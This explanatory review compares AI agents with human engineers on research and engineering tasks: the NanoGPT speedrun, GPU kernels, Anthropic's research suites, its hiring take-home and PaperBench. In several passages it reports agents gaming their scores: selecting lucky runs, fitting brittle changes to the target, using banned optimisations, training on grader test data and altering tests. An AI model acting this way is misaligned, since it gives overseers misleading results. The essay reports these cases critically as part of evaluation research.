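AIDE was built when a model wrote a program in one reply and the scaffold had to run it. Current models can run commands, read files and debug code within one long session. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, asked which parts of the older scaffolds still help. They fixed the budget at one A100 GPU and 24 hours for most comparisons, and changed one part of the scaffold at a time. Their main model was GLM 5.2.

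Letting the model work directly in a coding environment had by far the largest effect, while the choice of search strategy had hardly any. The widest gap between strategies was 2.7 percentile points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 6.6), with UCB1, a rule that balances pursuing high-scoring branches against trying unexplored ones, scoring higher than best-of-k.

Brilliantov and colleagues then removed the external search. Their simplest agent, Malena, works in a single session for the full 24 hours, and its scaffold mainly prompts it to continue whenever it stops. Malena's medal rate was 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher than those of the four search strategies. The team also ran four published scaffolds on the same hardware with the same models. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of competitions, and the best published scaffold won them in 47.1%. A published scaffold, MLEvolve,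 scored higher than Malena only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and the difference was within the margin of error.

Part of Malena's advantage comes from choosing its submission well. Best-of-k's submissions ranked 6.8 percentile points below the best programs it had produced, compared with 1.9 points for Malena. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that Malena's scores are comparable because it reuses the same validation code throughout its session. Each independent attempt has its own validation code, so a high score may only reflect an easy test. Running three Malena sessions in parallel on 14 harder tasks raised the percentile rank of the best available submissions from 69.3 to 71.8. The submissions chosen using the agents' own scores improved by about half as much, and their medal rate fell from 55.7% to 52.4%, a difference well within the noise.

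Other evidence favours elaborate scaffolds. The system in *MARS* (2026) clearly beat both AIDE and AIRA-dojo, the scaffold of Toledo and colleagues, under identical constraints. But those two scaffolds request one model reply at a time, so the result doesn't show that such a system would beat a plain coding session. The gains from evolutionary search in AIRA2 are stronger evidence, because its best-of-k workers could also run and debug their own code. Those workers used eight GPUs for up to 72 hours, 24 times the compute that Malena had. Search across shared results may well improve scores at that scale but make no visible difference on one GPU. Brilliantov and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their intervals are too wide for strong claims about effect sizes, and that they may have tuned their own agent more carefully than its rivals.

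Some of MLEvolve's developers have moved toward Malena's approach. In the scaffold that Du and colleagues built for MLExpert, the model decides which branch to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol scored one competition higher in that scaffold than in Codex, a general coding tool, while GLM-5.3 scored one competition lower in it than in Claude Code. For strong models that can run their own code, the choice of scaffold therefore probably distorts comparisons with people much less than it did in 2024.

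### Cheap labour and trustworthy scores

Comparing an agent's best of 16 attempts with one attempt by a person is unfair if the aim is to find out how reliable the agent is, but a company that wants a faster training program has no reason to care about the 15 failures. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr argues that benchmarks tend to give agents too little labour. In PaperBench, for instance, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The restriction was perhaps reasonable in early 2025, joelbkr grants, because agents at that time stopped improving after a few hours.

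Giving agents and engineers the same number of attempts is also a poor way to make the comparison fair. An engineer runs many small experiments in a day, most of them unsuccessful, and an agent may run hundreds in a single session. Hours, GPU-hours and money are better units. A 24-hour Malena session with GLM 5.2 cost about $12 in model usage and $24 to $85 for the GPU, so eight sessions would cost roughly $290 to $780. That is little compared with several days of a specialist's pay. But most of the cost is for computing, and eight attempts at an experiment that needs a thousand GPUs would be expensive whether an agent or an engineer designed them.

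Repeated attempts are a real advantage when the task supplies a trustworthy score. If an agent writes 16 versions of a GPU kernel, an engineer can check that each gives correct output, time them all again and use the fastest. Best-of-k is then a good way to do the job. Kaggle competitions are less clear-cut because the agent must choose a program using a noisy validation score. The benchmark should credit the agent only with that program's test result. Google DeepMind was right to use the average score for RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment, where the score is hidden, because nobody with the same problem at work could have identified the best attempt.

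Open-ended research has no such score for selecting the best attempt. If 16 agents each write a paper on the same question, an expert has to read the papers and decide which to believe. At three hours per paper, that takes 48 hours, which may be longer than the expert would have needed to run the decisive experiment. Expert judgement is also noisy, so luck will partly explain why one of the 16 papers looks best, as it does for the best of 100 training runs.

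## The budget at which people overtake agents: the NanoGPT speedrun

An AI company with $5,000 to spend on speeding up a training program can pay for about four days of an engineer's time, or for an agent and its experiments. METR's July 2026 note compares these options using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more with a smaller budget, and the human achieves more with a larger one. For the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in fast training, METR estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300.

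### Where the human gains came from

The speedrun suits this purpose because every record comes with public code and a description of the change. METR sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented in the speedrun made it another 1.6 times faster. The three factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31 times.

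Most of the borrowed techniques came early. Among the first 20 records, the only real invention was the Muon optimiser, but a third of the later records were inventions. One early contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library for attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on earlier ones. The record time was down to 3 minutes by January 2025 and stayed there until July, and contestants then cut it by another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. An agent that starts from a 2026 record can't get far with standard techniques, because people have already applied most of them.

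Four records up to April 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four ideas as fairly shallow, though a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. One of these agents, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. But the teams didn't disclose how much computing they used, and nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents. We therefore can't use these records to estimate the resources an agent needs for a 1% improvement.

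### What people pay for 1%

METR estimates that people now need about $2,500 of labour to cut the training time by 1%. A human budget of *x* dollars then gains *x* ÷ 2,500 per cent. If *a*(*x*) is the percentage that an agent gains with the same budget, the expenditure horizon is the *x* at which

*a*(*x*) = *x* ÷ 2,500

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300. Its gain at that budget was about 1.3% (3,300 ÷ 2,500), or 1.1 seconds off a training time of 85.56 seconds.

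If the two curves cross more than once, METR's review of capability metrics formally defines the horizon as the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats the human. If the agent is ahead at every budget, it has no finite horizon. METR argues that an agent ahead at every budget across all of frontier AI research would count as automated AI R&D by many definitions.

METR based the $2,500 figure on interviews and a language model's estimates. In the interviews, two prolific contributors recalled spending about 142 hours on six of their records, which together improved the time by 9.8%. That is 14.5 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code changes and discussions behind each record and estimate the work involved. Claude's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times Claude's, so METR multiplied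 all of Claude's estimates by 1.58 and got about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounded up.

The correction factor is rough because it is based on only six records. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost of a 1% improvement between $1,600 and $3,900. The individual records vary much more. One took five hours of work and gained 1.3%, while another took 16 hours and gained 0.3%. The judge also had trouble accounting for work that left no trace in the code. It estimated seven hours for a record whose contributor remembered spending 40, many of them reading papers.

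Most of the omissions make human work look cheaper than it is. One contributor estimated that he spent around 500 hours over the year on background thinking and chatting about ideas. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, compared with the average of 24 hours that contributors reported per record, so including it would roughly double the price of a 1% improvement. METR also leaves out the researchers whose papers inspired some of the changes and the people who tried to set a record and failed. It leaves out the contributors' GPU bills too, but these hardly matter. Each contributor spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all of their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas.

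More surprisingly, the cost of a 1% improvement did not rise as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The contributors explained that the remaining ideas were harder to find, but that their tools and intuitions had improved enough to compensate. METR doubts that this balance would hold over a wider range. Still, the steady cost makes it reasonable to treat human progress as linear over the 1% or 2% that an agent might gain.

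### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR gave six models one long run each, starting from record #78, from March 2026. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000 in model usage and GPU time. The agent had 32 H100s and could run several experiments in parallel. It could score a program any number of times and was told to confirm promising results with eight runs of the program.

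Agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task, so METR locked the files that measured time and loss. The agent's program had to submit its raw predictions, from which a protected script calculated the loss. Another check confirmed that the model was untrained when timing began, since an agent could otherwise have used one trained beforehand.

After the runs, METR did at least 40 retests of every solution reported as progress. The apparent progress of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, because both had been selecting lucky runs. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

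Comparing times from different machines would have been too imprecise to be useful for gains this small. In an example from METR, a contributor who reran an official record of 86.10 seconds could only match it to within 0.7%, finishing in 86.74 seconds. That gap is about half of Opus 4.8's total gain over five days. Contestants therefore rerun the old record on their own machine and claim only their improvement over that time.

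### Which changes the maintainer would accept

METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 he or she would merge into the public code.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the schedule from 1,450 to 1,390 steps and give the final stage, with long texts, a larger share of them | 0.6–0.8% | Mergeable, good |
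| Opus 4.8 | Reduce the short attention window in the final stage | 0.6% | Mergeable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule until the loss hits the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| Opus 4.8 | Widen an attention window at the very end | 0.1% | Mergeable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Prevent memory crashes during compilation | About 0 | Reject, no impact |
| GPT-5.5 | Use a running average of the output layer's weights for the final loss check | 0.5% | Mergeable, good |
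| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating parts of the model once the loss is within about 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Rewrite the code that loads training data | 0.4% | Mergeable, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freeze some small parameters for the last 40 or so steps | 0.1–0.2% | Mergeable, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Train for longer at the final learning rate | 0.1% | Mergeable, less general |

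The two brittle changes exploit the speedrun's exact target. They help a program reach a loss of 3.28 slightly sooner but would be of little use for training a model for another purpose. METR regards them as a special case of reward hacking, which means gaming the score. The maintainer was more lenient and thought freezing parts of a model late in training was a reasonable technique that the agent had fitted too closely to this target.

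The maintainer's favourite was the data-loading change, which GPT-5.5 found by examining how long each training step took, much as a human engineer might. Most of the other work was small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs".

The gains in the table add up to about 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1.65% for GPT-5.5, but the finished programs were only about 1.5% and 1% faster when retested. Noise in the intermediate scores probably explains much of the difference, though some of the changes may also overlap. The maintainer would accept seven of the ten changes. METR estimates that these account for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, which leaves useful gains of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. At $2,500 per 1% speedup, an engineer would match those gains for $2,250 and $1,250, so these amounts would be upper limits on the two agents' horizons if only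 mergeable changes counted.

### Why running the agent twice doesn't double the gain

A $3,300 run of Opus 4.8 buys a 1.3% improvement, but two such runs wouldn't buy 2.6%. METR explains this with what it calls the apple-picking model, in which possible improvements are like apples on a tree, and an agent picks the low ones cheaply but can't reach the high ones. A second run mostly finds the same apples again if it starts from the original program, and finds few low apples left if it starts from the improved one.

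A small invented example makes the arithmetic clear. Suppose that improvements worth 1.5% are within the agent's reach, about what Opus 4.8 ended up with, and that every $1,000 finds half of whatever remains. Then

*a*(*x*) = 1.5 × (1 − 2^(−*x*/1,000))

The agent gains 0.75% for the first $1,000, while a person would gain 0.4%. By $3,000 the agent has gained 1.31% and the person would have gained 1.20%. The person overtakes the agent at about $3,400. Spending another $3,400 after that would add only 0.13% to the agent's gain, but 1.36% to the person's.

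In this example, the company would do best to stop the agent well before its expenditure horizon. After about $1,400, the agent has gained 0.92%. A person would have charged $2,300 for the same gain, so the company has saved about $900. Beyond that point, the next dollar buys more improvement if it is spent on the person. At the horizon, the saving is zero because both would have cost the same for the same gain. METR considers this saving a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value, but prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate. However, a longer horizon can wrongly suggest that the agent has saved the company that much money.

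The model also predicts that earlier work by agents will shorten a new agent's horizon, while earlier human work won't change how the agent compares with people. Record #78 already contained improvements by agents, including Station's, so some of the easy ones had been found before METR started.

### A different price for human work

Because the cost of human improvements is so uncertain, METR recalculated the horizons assuming that a 1% improvement costs $1,000, $2,500 or $10,000. The last two columns here are calculated, one from Opus 4.8's horizon and the other from the invented curve above.

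| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's gain at its horizon | Horizon on the invented curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 | 0.12% | $110 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 | 1.32% | $3,400 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 | 1.44% | $15,000 |

METR argues that the agent's gain at the crossing should be fairly stable even if the human price is wrong. This is true between $2,500 and $10,000, where Opus 4.8 has found nearly everything it will find, but clearly false at $1,000, where the gain drops to less than a tenth and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of Opus 4.8.

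The invented curve suggests why. It starts at 1.04% improvement per $1,000, barely faster than the person's 1% per $1,000, so the person catches up almost immediately. METR warns that a horizon can be unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, and this seems to be such a case. The close match between the invented curve and Opus 4.8's horizons is weak evidence for the apple-picking model, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit three points fairly easily. METR describes the newer models' gains as growing roughly with the logarithm of spending, which is a different shape from the invented curve.

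The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 limit on a run, so it must depend on an assumption about what Opus 4.8 would have done with more money. The retested gains of 1.5% and 1% are much more reliable than any of the horizons, because they don't depend on people's memories of how long they worked.

### How the set-up affects the result

Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold was inefficient. With 32 GPUs always available, the agents ran a large number of experiments. A run that spent $8,000 of its $10,000 on GPUs would have used about as much as both contributors together spent on all their records. People worked mostly on a single GPU and used eight for the final tests.

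A better scaffold could make the same gain much cheaper, but it would barely raise the horizon unless it also helped the agent find new improvements. Even if Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain had been free, a person could match it for $3,750, so the horizon could be at most $450 above the published one.

Starting from an older record would remove the earlier agents' contributions, but it creates the worse problem that models may have already learned some of the improvements that followed it. METR found this when it first tried record #12, from November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 even wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements. METR discarded those runs as evidence. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after #78 when METR asked about them. However, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train models on the speedrun itself, and such training could make an agent look better here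 than on a new problem.

METR didn't test people working with agents. A contributor might leave the tuning to an agent and work on a new attention design, and together they could do better than either alone. METR expects this if people use the agents efficiently, though it also cites evidence that AI help can make people less productive. The small horizons are therefore weak evidence of how much faster the speedrun would go if every contributor had Opus 4.8.

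### Newer models on the optimiser track

The newest models METR ran were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers newer models, but on the speedrun's optimiser track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Its agents had no internet access and started from a tuned baseline that needed 3,290 steps. The best human claim at the time was 2,600 steps, 690 fewer than the baseline.

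Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the results for 18 models, some of which had much longer runs than others.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Share of human lead recovered | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (better of two scaffolds) | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
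| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

After a day, Fable 5 was 170 steps ahead of Opus 4.8. That is about three times the typical difference between two runs of the same model (54 steps), so it is unlikely to be luck. The 35-step difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point could easily be luck. Prime Intellect started most models at least three times and continued only the most promising run, so these are best-of-k results.

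METR's agents had to improve on a recent record, whereas Prime Intellect's began far behind one and could catch up with techniques that people had already found, so we can't conclude that Fable 5 would be four fifths as good as people in METR's test. According to Prime Intellect, all the winning ingredients resembled methods in the literature, and no run produced a fundamentally new one. The agents in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), an earlier experiment on the same track, did start near the human frontier. Opus 4.7 reduced the human baseline of 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% gain. The experiment used about 14,000 GPU-hours across two agents.

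Nobody can calculate an expenditure horizon from the August results either, because Prime Intellect did not estimate the cost of the human improvements on this track. Fable 5's best run used about 1,670 GPU-hours, or $5,800 at $3.49 an hour, before the charge for the model itself. If people had needed $50,000 of labour to get from 3,290 steps to 2,726, the run would be cheap by comparison. If they had mostly imported known methods, it might not be. METR estimates that a 1% improvement cost only about $200 in the early part of the main speedrun, when contestants were importing such methods.

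## Tasks on which agents match or beat engineers

The NanoGPT speedrun is a hard test for agents because people had spent almost two years improving the program before METR's agents started on it. Agents do much better relative to engineers when the starting program is slow, the score comes back quickly and the useful techniques are well known. Work on GPU kernels usually meets all three conditions.

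### GPU kernels

A kernel runs on the GPU as thousands of copies that work on different parts of the data at once. Making one fast is hard because the GPU can usually do arithmetic faster than it can fetch numbers from its main memory. To compute the prefix sum, the running total from RE-Bench, over a billion four-byte numbers, a kernel has to read 4 gigabytes and write 4 gigabytes. An H100's memory moves roughly 3.3 terabytes per second, so this takes at least about 2.4 milliseconds. A kernel that also stores an intermediate result for every number and reads it back moves twice as much data and needs at least 4.8 milliseconds. Much of kernel tuning consists of removing such extra memory reads and writes.

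An engineer can find out within seconds whether a change to a kernel helped, by comparing the kernel's output with that of a slow, trusted version and then timing the kernel. If each test takes ten seconds, an agent can run 2,880 of them in eight hours, compared with three consecutive training runs of 2.5 hours each.

On RE-Bench, an agent wrote a faster prefix-sum kernel than any of the roughly ten human experts who attempted the task. Each expert had eight hours and could check their kernel's running time as often as they liked. But the agent's kernel was the best from many attempts that METR ran.

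Anthropic has its own kernel task and publishes the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists a best speedup of 49 times for Claude Opus 4 and 109 times for Sonnet 4.5. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a best speedup of 252 times, and Anthropic reports 399 times for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a person would need about one hour to make this kernel 4 times faster, 8 hours for 200 times and 40 hours for 300 times.

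This scale is uneven. The first working day of human effort corresponds to a 200-fold speedup, and the next four days add only another factor of 1.5. A modest gain in speed near the top therefore looks like a large gain in human hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup in the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental one, so changing the scaffold moved the same model from just under a day of human work to more than a week.

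Fast scoring also gives an agent many chances to game the score. Anthropic used to run two more variants of the kernel task, which banned certain optimisations. The scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to see whether it could do more. Models often responded by using the banned optimisations, and the grading program failed to reject them. Anthropic stopped relying on those variants because the scores measured a mixture of skill and willingness to break the rules. In another case, an Anthropic employee asked Mythos Preview to speed up some code. After the real work was over, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code. The median time was about 7.58 microseconds, and the model recorded a chance result of 7.473 microseconds as its new best.

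### Anthropic's six research tasks

The kernel task is one of six in Anthropic's first internal suite of AI research tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Estimated human level | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Speed up a computation | 4× in 1 hour, 200× in 8, 300× in 40 | 252× | 399× |
| Time-series forecasting | Predict later values in a series with the smallest squared error | 5.3 in 40 hours | 5.71 | 4.55 |
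| Text-based reinforcement learning | Write a scaffold that makes a weaker model much better at a text-based task | 0.9 in 8 hours | 0.975 | Not reported |
| Language-model training | Speed up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor (CPU) | 4× in 4–8 hours | 16.5× | 51.9× |
| Quadruped control | Train a four-legged robot to move, using rewards | 12 in 4 hours | 19.5 | 30.9 |
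| Novel compiler | Write a compiler for an unusual new programming language, given a specification and test cases | 90% of complex tests in 40 hours | 69% | 77% |

The human levels here are estimates. Experts wrote reference solutions for most of the tasks, and Anthropic judged how many hours of human effort a given score represents. Its system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 don't describe any timed human attempts like those METR collected from experts on RE-Bench. The estimates may be good, but there is no way to calculate their margin of error without such attempts.

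Most of the model scores are the best of several attempts, although the language-model training figure is an average. Best scores can vary a lot. Sonnet 4.5 had a forecasting error of 5.30, which was better than the later Opus 4.5 (5.71) and Opus 4.6 (5.8). In some forecasting attempts, Mythos Preview found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded attempts like these from the final scores and had people check every top-scoring attempt.

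Mythos Preview passed all the 4-hour and 8-hour levels and two of the three 40-hour levels, missing only the one for the compiler task. Anthropic also claims in its card that the model exceeds the top human thresholds on all these tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a 77% pass rate and a threshold of 90%.

Anthropic built the suite to rule out dangerous research ability, reasoning that a model that fails these tasks can't do a researcher's whole job. Anthropic no longer treats the suite as evidence that its models lack this ability, and relies mainly on its staff's experience with the models. In July 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

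Anthropic made a second suite from its research training materials and scaled-down versions of projects its researchers had worked on. Scores on it rose only from 0.604 for Opus 4.5 to 0.65 for Mythos Preview, while the speedup on the training task tripled. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since a speedup has no fixed ceiling, but the difference is consistent with models improving fastest on tasks where they can measure every change.

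### What a 52-fold speedup means

The most quoted result comes from the language-model training task. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports average speedups of about 3 times for Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The faster code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original.

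If the starting program took 520 seconds, the person's version would take 130 seconds and Mythos Preview's would take 10, a speedup of 52 times. If Anthropic had handed out the 130-second program instead, the same 10-second result would count as a speedup of 13 times, so the model would score a quarter as high for equally good code.

A large multiple is also easy to reach when the starting code has several independent faults. A slow program might use one processor core out of eight, handle numbers singly instead of in groups of four, and spend three eighths of its remaining time on needless work. Fixing all of this gives

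8 × 4 × 1.6 ≈ 51

These are standard fixes that a serious training program would already include. Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 is not a real-world training speedup. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already made the obvious fixes, Claude Opus 4.8 reduced training time by only about 1.5%.

Anthropic recommends comparing models with one another and with the skilled human rather than relying on the absolute speedup. This is sensible, because Mythos Preview's program would be 13 times as fast as the person's however fast the starting code was. But the person stops after four to eight hours. On the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that people go from a 4-fold speedup at one hour to a 200-fold speedup at eight, so an early cut-off can make people look much worse than they would a few days later.

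### A hiring test that Claude passed

Anthropic has much better human data from its hiring test for performance engineers. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* describes how he designed the test and why he had to keep replacing it. Applicants receive a working but slow program for a simulated accelerator, a chip for fast parallel computing. They try to speed it up by spreading the work across the chip's parallel units and managing its small, fast memory by hand. The score is the number of clock cycles the program takes, so lower is better. More than 1,000 applicants have taken the test since early 2024. They had four hours at first and two hours in a later version, and they could use AI tools.

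By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by giving the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every applicant's four-hour result. Hume wrote a new version of the test that started at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle. The new version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour.

At that point Opus 4.5 stopped, having concluded, as most people do, that memory speed made further progress impossible. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick that gets around the limit and matched the best human two-hour result in the same time. The best human also had help, having used Claude 4 heavily. Opus 4.5 did better still in two hours in Anthropic's internal scaffold, which gives a model more computation, and this suggests that the hint wasn't essential.

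Hume reports that, with unlimited time, the fastest human solution was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved when he wrote his account. Applicants typically spend half of a two-hour test reading and understanding the problem, so a short time limit disadvantages them far more than it does a model.

Anthropic then released the test publicly, and outsiders have kept working on it. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (sambhavg, 2026) reports a score of 1,218 cycles. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, a page for a community leaderboard, lists reference runs by newer models.

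| Solver | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, internal scaffold | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ordinary session; about equal to the best human | 2 hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, internal scaffold | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, internal scaffold | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved scaffold | Many hours | 1,363 |
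| sambhavg | No limit | 1,218 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

Fable 5 used 27% fewer cycles than the best Opus 4.5 run. Hume did not publish the cycle count of the fastest human solution, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5 has overtaken it. Paradigm cautions that its reference runs are single data points that others may be unable to reproduce. The newer models may also have learned from solutions that people posted online after the release. On the first day of the public challenge, every submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because language models had cheated by altering the tests to make the problem easier.

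The speedup on the hiring test also depends on the starting code. The public version starts with code that takes 147,734 cycles, but applicants on the two-hour version started with faster code that took 18,532. Opus 4.5's 1,790 cycles is a speedup of about 83 times over the first and about 10 times over the second.

Among people, the test seems to have predicted job performance well. The top scorer in an early batch started optimising kernels immediately and found a workaround for a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. A person who does well in a few hours probably also has the debugging skill and persistence the job needs. These abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in a model. Opus 4.5 matched the best applicants on the test, but Anthropic still needed more engineers. Hume says the engineers' work now includes more hard debugging, systems design and checking whether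 systems are correct.

### Alignment research with a numerical score

Kernel tuning is engineering, but agents have also beaten people on some questions about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open problem: how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The score is the share of a performance gap that the new training method recovers:

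(result − weak supervisor's result) ÷ (result after training on correct answers − weak supervisor's result)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the strong model gets 90% after training on correct answers, a method that reaches 75% recovers half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, according to Anthropic. The agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97% in 800 agent-hours, using about $18,000 of compute. If the two people worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours. The difference in cost is much smaller, since 80 hours of human work at METR's rate of $150 an hour costs $12,000 before compute. Even so, the agents' 97% is hard to explain by budget alone, unless the researchers were about to make a breakthrough when they stopped.

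The agents' method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, which is an important weakness in the result. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves under those rules.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable. The agents found methods that worked on the target benchmarks for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These checks make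 it unlikely that the agents had merely learned the quirks of one benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with ideas from experienced human researchers. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the researchers 20%. This comparison needs caution because the agents tested repeatedly and could replace a method that scored badly. If the researchers each contributed one idea and never saw its score, the difference reflects the value of feedback as much as the quality of the ideas. A fairer test would give the researchers the same benchmarks, the same compute and several rounds in which to revise.

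In another experiment, agents that started from human ideas did no better. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That may be true for problems like these, but an agent that can test many methods soon recovers from a poor first idea, so its starting point matters little. Advice should help more when the budget allows only two or three experiments. The title of one version of the paper limits the claim to "well-characterized" alignment failures, for which other researchers have already done the hard work of turning a vague worry like deception into a benchmark.

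### What the favourable tasks share

All of these tasks have a score that an agent can easily check many times. A mediocre idea does little harm, because the agent measures it and moves on. Hume's attempts to replace his hiring test are evidence about whether such a score is enough for agents to match or beat engineers.

For one replacement, Hume used a hard problem from his own work, which involved rearranging data in a chip's memory without causing conflicts. Opus 4.5 solved it once it had a longer thinking budget. Hume now thinks the problem was a poor choice, because engineers on many platforms have struggled with it and the model had plenty of relevant training data. He then wrote puzzles that have to be solved in as few instructions as possible, using a tiny, heavily restricted instruction set. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tried, and colleagues who were new to the puzzles could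 still outperform it.

The puzzles are about as easy to score as the memory problem, and both are self-contained. The most plausible reason for the different results is that the model knew relevant techniques for one and not the other. The evidence is modest, though, because Hume was looking for a problem that Claude would fail. His success shows that such problems exist but not that they are common. Opus 4.5 also dates from 2025, and newer models might do better.

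The same explanation fits the compiler task, which uses a new and unusual programming language and is the only one of Anthropic's six tasks on which Mythos Preview missed a human level. But Mythos Preview passed 77% of the harder tests, up from about 30% for Sonnet 4.5 seven months earlier, so newer models may be overcoming this handicap fairly quickly. The weak-to-strong problem had no known solution either, but agents did very well on it with 800 hours of trial and error. Running many cheap experiments can evidently make up for some lack of known techniques.

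The favourable tasks also contain nearly all the information that the solver needs. Hume's memory problem initially left out a constraint. Opus 4.5 found an elegant way to avoid rearranging the data by rewriting the whole computation, but this would not have worked in Hume's real case, so he changed the problem to rule it out. At work, such a constraint may be known only to a colleague or buried in another team's code. Mythos Preview made a similar mistake in a tutorial on adapting GPU optimisations to a different accelerator. It had read the kernel's source code but had not checked which solution Anthropic's production models used, so the tutorial's main argument was irrelevant. A timing test could not have caught this error, which was unrelated to the kernel's speed.

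## Replicating and rediscovering published research

Engineers often have to rebuild a promising method from a paper because the paper leaves out details and the original code may be missing or broken. Replication tests give an agent this task. The paper supplies the idea and reports that it worked, so the agent has to write the code, run the experiments and get a similar result. In a rediscovery test, the agent starts roughly where the human researchers started, but without their idea. An agent that passes the replication test but fails the rediscovery test mainly lacks ideas, while one that fails both also has trouble carrying them out.

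### How PaperBench grades a replication

PaperBench, OpenAI's replication test, uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning selected for talks or as highlights. The agent receives a paper and a list of clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code from scratch, including a script that reruns the experiments. It may browse the internet but not look at the authors' code or other replications. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden websites and gave 10 of the 646 runs a score of zero.

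When the agent has finished, the benchmark copies the agent's code to a clean machine and runs the script there, so a result counts only if the code can reproduce it. Grading follows a rubric that the agent never sees. The rubric divides the paper's contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, down to ones that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements, each graded pass or fail.

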